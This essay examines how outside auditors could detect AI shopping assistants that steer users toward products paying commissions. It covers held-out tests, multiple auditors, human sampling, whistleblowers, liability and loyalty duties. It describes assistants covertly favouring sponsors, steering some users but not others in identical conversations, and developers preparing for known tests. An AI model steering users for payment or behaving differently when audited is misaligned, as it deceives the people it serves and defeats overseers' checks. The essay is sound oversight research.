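In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Body for frontier models that would only partly follow this principle. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that the body would first develop its tests in consultation with the AI companies, and only "eventually" build its own held-out tests, which the companies have not seen. Hassabis also expects industry to provide most of the funding. Consulting the companies early may be sensible, since they know their models best, but it gives them influence over the tests when everyone else has the least experience with them.

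Secrecy also lets an auditor choose convenient test cases after seeing the results. To prevent this, she could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file before she starts, and the file itself afterwards. Anyone could then check that she hadn't changed the file.

Each audit would need fresh requests, because sending a request to the developer's servers reveals it. Old requests would still be useful for comparison. If payment changed 5 recommendations in 1,000 on last year's published requests and 30 in 1,000 on new ones, the developer had probably prepared for the old test. An assistant could still recognise an audit by its style, and an employee of the auditor could still sell the file of requests.

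### Three auditors and their shared mistakes

Using several auditors should reduce the damage from any one auditor's mistakes or favouritism. Suppose three auditing programs built on different models each miss 20% of steering cases. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share the same fault, all three will miss the same 20% of cases, and the two extra auditors will add expense without detecting anything more.

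Real programs would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a share b of steering cases lies in a blind spot common to all three programs. Outside it, each program misses a share m of cases independently, and each still misses 20% overall. Then

chance that all three miss = b + (1 − b) × m³, where b + (1 − b) × m = 20%.

| Cases in the shared blind spot | Cases that all three miss |
|---|---|
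| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

Three auditors who share a small blind spot still miss far fewer cases than one auditor would. But if all three overlook the same 5% of cases, they miss almost seven times as many as they would if their errors were independent. Adding more auditors hardly helps, because ten with the same blind spot would still miss that 5%.

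Nobody seems to have measured how often auditing programs miss the same steering. Their errors may overlap, since models from several companies shared a preference for product descriptions written by AI. A supervisor could measure the overlap by planting 200 known cases of steering and having three programs look for them. If each program missed 40 cases and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same one or two. If all three missed the same dozen, that would be clear evidence of a shared fault.

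Varying the method may therefore matter more than varying the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessors who apply a different method can show whether a safety conclusion holds up. To check for steering, one auditor could run paired tests, another could trace payments through the accounts, and a third could pose as shoppers whose preferences are fixed from the first question. Because the methods differ, a single misconfigured judge model couldn't distort all three results.

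The supervisor also has to decide what to do when the programs disagree. Suppose each program wrongly flags an honest assistant 5% of the time, and all errors are independent. If one flag is enough to fail an assistant, honest assistants fail about 14% of the time. If two flags are required, honest assistants fail 0.7% of the time, but steered assistants pass about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. It makes more sense to treat a single flag as a reason for closer inspection than as proof.

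Finding several independent auditors could be difficult. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a U.S. government report on AI accountability, says that robust evaluation depends on qualified auditors and other testers, and that demand for these experts far exceeds supply. Some may also have ties to the developer's competitors. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, because it bars control by the audited company but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. A competitor's influence could also distort the result, by making the auditor too harsh.

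### People who check the software

A human reviewer can read a random sample of an auditing program's verdicts, though not all of them. The closest precedent comes from Gujarat, where college staff repeated a fifth of the pollution auditors' measurements. In a steering audit, the supervisor would draw the sample, mostly from the passes, because a developer that had influenced the program would want false passes.

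If 2% of the program's passes are wrong, a random sample of 150 would contain at least one wrong pass about 95% of the time. A reviewer who recognised only half of the wrong passes would find at least one about 78% of the time. People also tend to defer to automated advice, so the supervisor should hide the program's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own.

This design would expose a judge model that someone had instructed to be lenient, but it would miss faults that don't show up in a transcript. In Li's headphone experiment, the assistant steered one user and served another well, but their conversations were identical, so no reviewer could have told them apart.

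### Keeping objections on the record

Krishnan considered a rule for his simulated auditors under which an objection stands until the company supplies the missing proof or the auditor explains why the objection was mistaken. A developer's offer to label sponsored products and monitor the problem would not remove the objection, because it is not evidence about the effect of payment. A contract showing that the commission had ended before the test would be such evidence.

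Dividing the work would make the rule harder to evade. Bak-Coleman describes a policy of two American heart associations that lets experts with ties to an affected company discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the relevant recommendations. Similarly, the auditor who talks to the developer could present the developer's reply to a colleague, who alone would decide whether to withdraw the objection.

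The auditor could also sign a statement listing every withdrawal and the evidence for it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar certificate in public contracting, in which bidders attest that they have not consulted their competitors. The certificate doesn't prevent collusion, but it makes collusion easier to prosecute.

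However, an auditor who wants to please a client can raise no objection in the first place. Auditing software should therefore save its first verdict automatically, before anyone at the developer sees it.

### Audits by consumer organisations

A consumer organisation that audits an assistant with its members' money has no contract with the developer to lose. Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes companies and civil-society groups, says AI assurance could come from independent civil-society researchers as well as firms that charge a fee. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in 2023, wants every auditor to be accountable only to the public or a regulator, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). A consumer organisation could meet that standard more easily than a commercial firm.

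A consumer organisation could choose an audit criterion that matters to shoppers. Its members could donate their conversations and receipts, giving it a sample of real requests instead of invented ones. No consumer organisation seems to have published an audit of whether payment steers an AI assistant's advice. An organisation would lose its independence if it earned commissions from shops.

A consumer organisation's main weakness as an auditor would be access, since it can't make a developer switch commissions on and off. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cites research arguing that access to inputs and outputs alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports on a workshop where Deborah Raji, who has studied and carried out outside audits, listed a lack of protection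 against retaliation among the barriers to them. Many speakers there wanted a legal "safe harbor" for outside testers, which could mean that a developer couldn't sue a consumer organisation or close its accounts for running a paired test in good faith.

A developer can admit auditors and later deny them access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of being invited back, which may influence even an auditor with no other tie to the company. A legal right to inspect would remove this pressure because auditors would no longer need an invitation.

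### Employees who report steering

Some of a developer's employees know things that outsiders can't see, such as the commission settings or an instruction to leave a rival's best feature out of a question. Whistleblower laws protect people who report such things, and some also reward them. Idowu and colleagues cite the EU's 2019 directive, which requires safe reporting channels and protection from retaliation. They also cite American evidence that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase high-quality tips.

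Rewards also make it more expensive for a developer to buy its employees' silence. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million if steering comes to light, half in commissions and half in a fine, and the law gives an informant 10% of the fine. Keeping one employee quiet would cost about $5 million. If 30 employees knew, it would cost $150 million, more than the developer stood to lose. This assumes that employees recognise the steering, but perhaps none of them do if a model has learned from past sales to favour sponsors.

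A promise to admit evaluators is also less useful if staff are afraid to speak to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, but a law could reduce such disputes by stating what employees may tell an auditor.

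Companies can be rewarded for reporting too. When European truck makers fixed prices, MAN revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. If the first to report a secret deal between a developer and its auditor went unpunished, each would have reason to distrust the other.

A tip still needs supporting evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Useful records for investigating steering would include old versions of the model, its hidden instructions and the commissions in force on each date.

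### Making auditors pay for false findings

An auditor who had to compensate users after wrongly approving an algorithm would have less reason to please the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. An inspector that also insures a boiler loses money when it approves a dangerous one.

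Liability depends on someone else testing the auditor's work, because steering is harder to notice than an explosion. In earlier examples, steering cost users $20 million a year, and an honest auditor gave up $2.5 million in expected fees. If a false pass had a 10% chance of being discovered, a dishonest auditor liable for the full $20 million would pay only $2 million on average, less than the fees it would lose by being honest. If random repeat tests raised that chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $4 million, and honesty would be cheaper.

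A small audit firm could go bankrupt before paying $20 million, so the law would probably have to require insurance. The law should also make auditors liable for failing good assistants, because an auditor liable only for passing bad ones would have a reason to fail good ones. Proving that a finding was false requires a precise criterion. In Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a reason to back assurance with accountability and enforcement when it fails.

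### A shopping agent that owes loyalty to its user

Another approach is to limit what the algorithm may do, so that auditors have less to look for. Braverman (2020), in *We need a personal digital advocate*, proposes software that a consumer would hire to compare offers, haggle and claim refunds, and that the law would require to work only in her interest. He compares it to a car buyer's adviser who knows what previous customers paid. He doubts that more rules for sellers would be enough. A laboratory can test a toy for lead, but a company can argue for years about whether a notice on page 15 of a contract gave "fair warning" of a price rise.

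Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects an advocate paid by commission to end up serving sellers, because they have money and data while consumers can't judge how well the advocate works. He would not let consumers opt out of the protection, just as a psychologist's client can't accept lower fees in exchange for letting the psychologist sell her secrets to marketers. Consumers would have to pay the advocate another way. He estimates the cost at no more than $100 per user per year, based on what Facebook costs to run.

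Braverman also considers an advocate that collects commissions and gives them to the user in cash. In the worked example, option A is worth 100 to the user, while option B is worth 92 and pays a commission of 20. If she receives the whole commission, B leaves her with 112, and recommending it is no longer steering. She needs at least 8 of the 20 to do as well as she would with A, so if the advocate keeps 14 and gives her 6, she loses by taking B. He thinks that without strong rules or norms, advocates that kept more of the money would drive out those that passed it on.

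More recent legal work reaches similar conclusions about AI agents. Van Loo would place a fiduciary duty on at least some of them, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* holds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody suffers harm. A duty that banned commissions altogether would make the auditor's job easier, because she could look for payments in the developer's accounts without having to prove that they changed any recommendation. She might still miss benefits under another name, such as a licensing deal or a discount from a sister company.

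Someone would still have to verify that the advocates are loyal to users. Braverman suggests a regulatory board, like those for lawyers and doctors, to define a user's "best interest" and license the advocates. But "best interest", like "fair warning", is much harder to measure than lead in paint, so the board would face the same problem he sees in existing rules. Developers would also have reason to lobby the board, and Stigler's theory predicts that an established industry will try to use licensing to keep competitors out. Banning a model is also harder than disbarring a lawyer because, as Idowu and colleagues note, the developer could make a tiny change to the model and release it under a new name. The licence should therefore belong to the company rather than the model.

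Advocates could do some of the checking themselves. Braverman wants them to pool their clients' transactions, which would help them detect sellers that charge some customers more than others. The same data could show that one company's advocate kept recommending options that other advocates rejected. That would be a reason to investigate the advocate, but it wouldn't show whether the advocate was disloyal or just bad at choosing products.

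### Testing the designs against known failures

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Dividing the audit doesn't prevent these failures by itself. Five bodies could examine the final recommendation and ignore the questions that led to it. They could also share a mandate that covers only catastrophes, or help a developer advertise a certificate that doesn't cover commissions.

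Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a steering audit, somebody must be able to order a refund, impose a fine or make the developer remove a commission from its ranking. Otherwise, the developer can publish an excellent audit and keep steering consumers.

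The table compares how well the designs, and the random assignment and central payment used in Gujarat, address four threats. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tested these designs on shopping assistants. Lack of access is the hardest threat to remove, because only a legal right to inspect deals with it directly, and legislators have to grant that right while developers lobby them.

| Design | Lobbying | Payment by the developer | Influence on criteria | Lack of access |
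|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria with reasons | Partly, by exposing it | No | Yes | No |
| Withheld test cases | No | No | Partly, by preventing rehearsal | No |
| Several auditors with different methods | No | Partly, if their income is separate | Partly | No |
| Human review of a random sample | No | Partly | Partly, by exposing lenient judges | No |
| Objections withdrawn only on new evidence | No | Partly | No | Partly, by making the developer supply proof |
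| Audits by consumer organisations | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Liability for false findings | No | Partly, if somebody repeats the tests | No | No |
| Duty of loyalty without commissions | No | No | Partly, by simplifying the criterion | No |
| Random assignment and central payment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Legal right to inspect | No | Partly, by securing future access | No | Yes |
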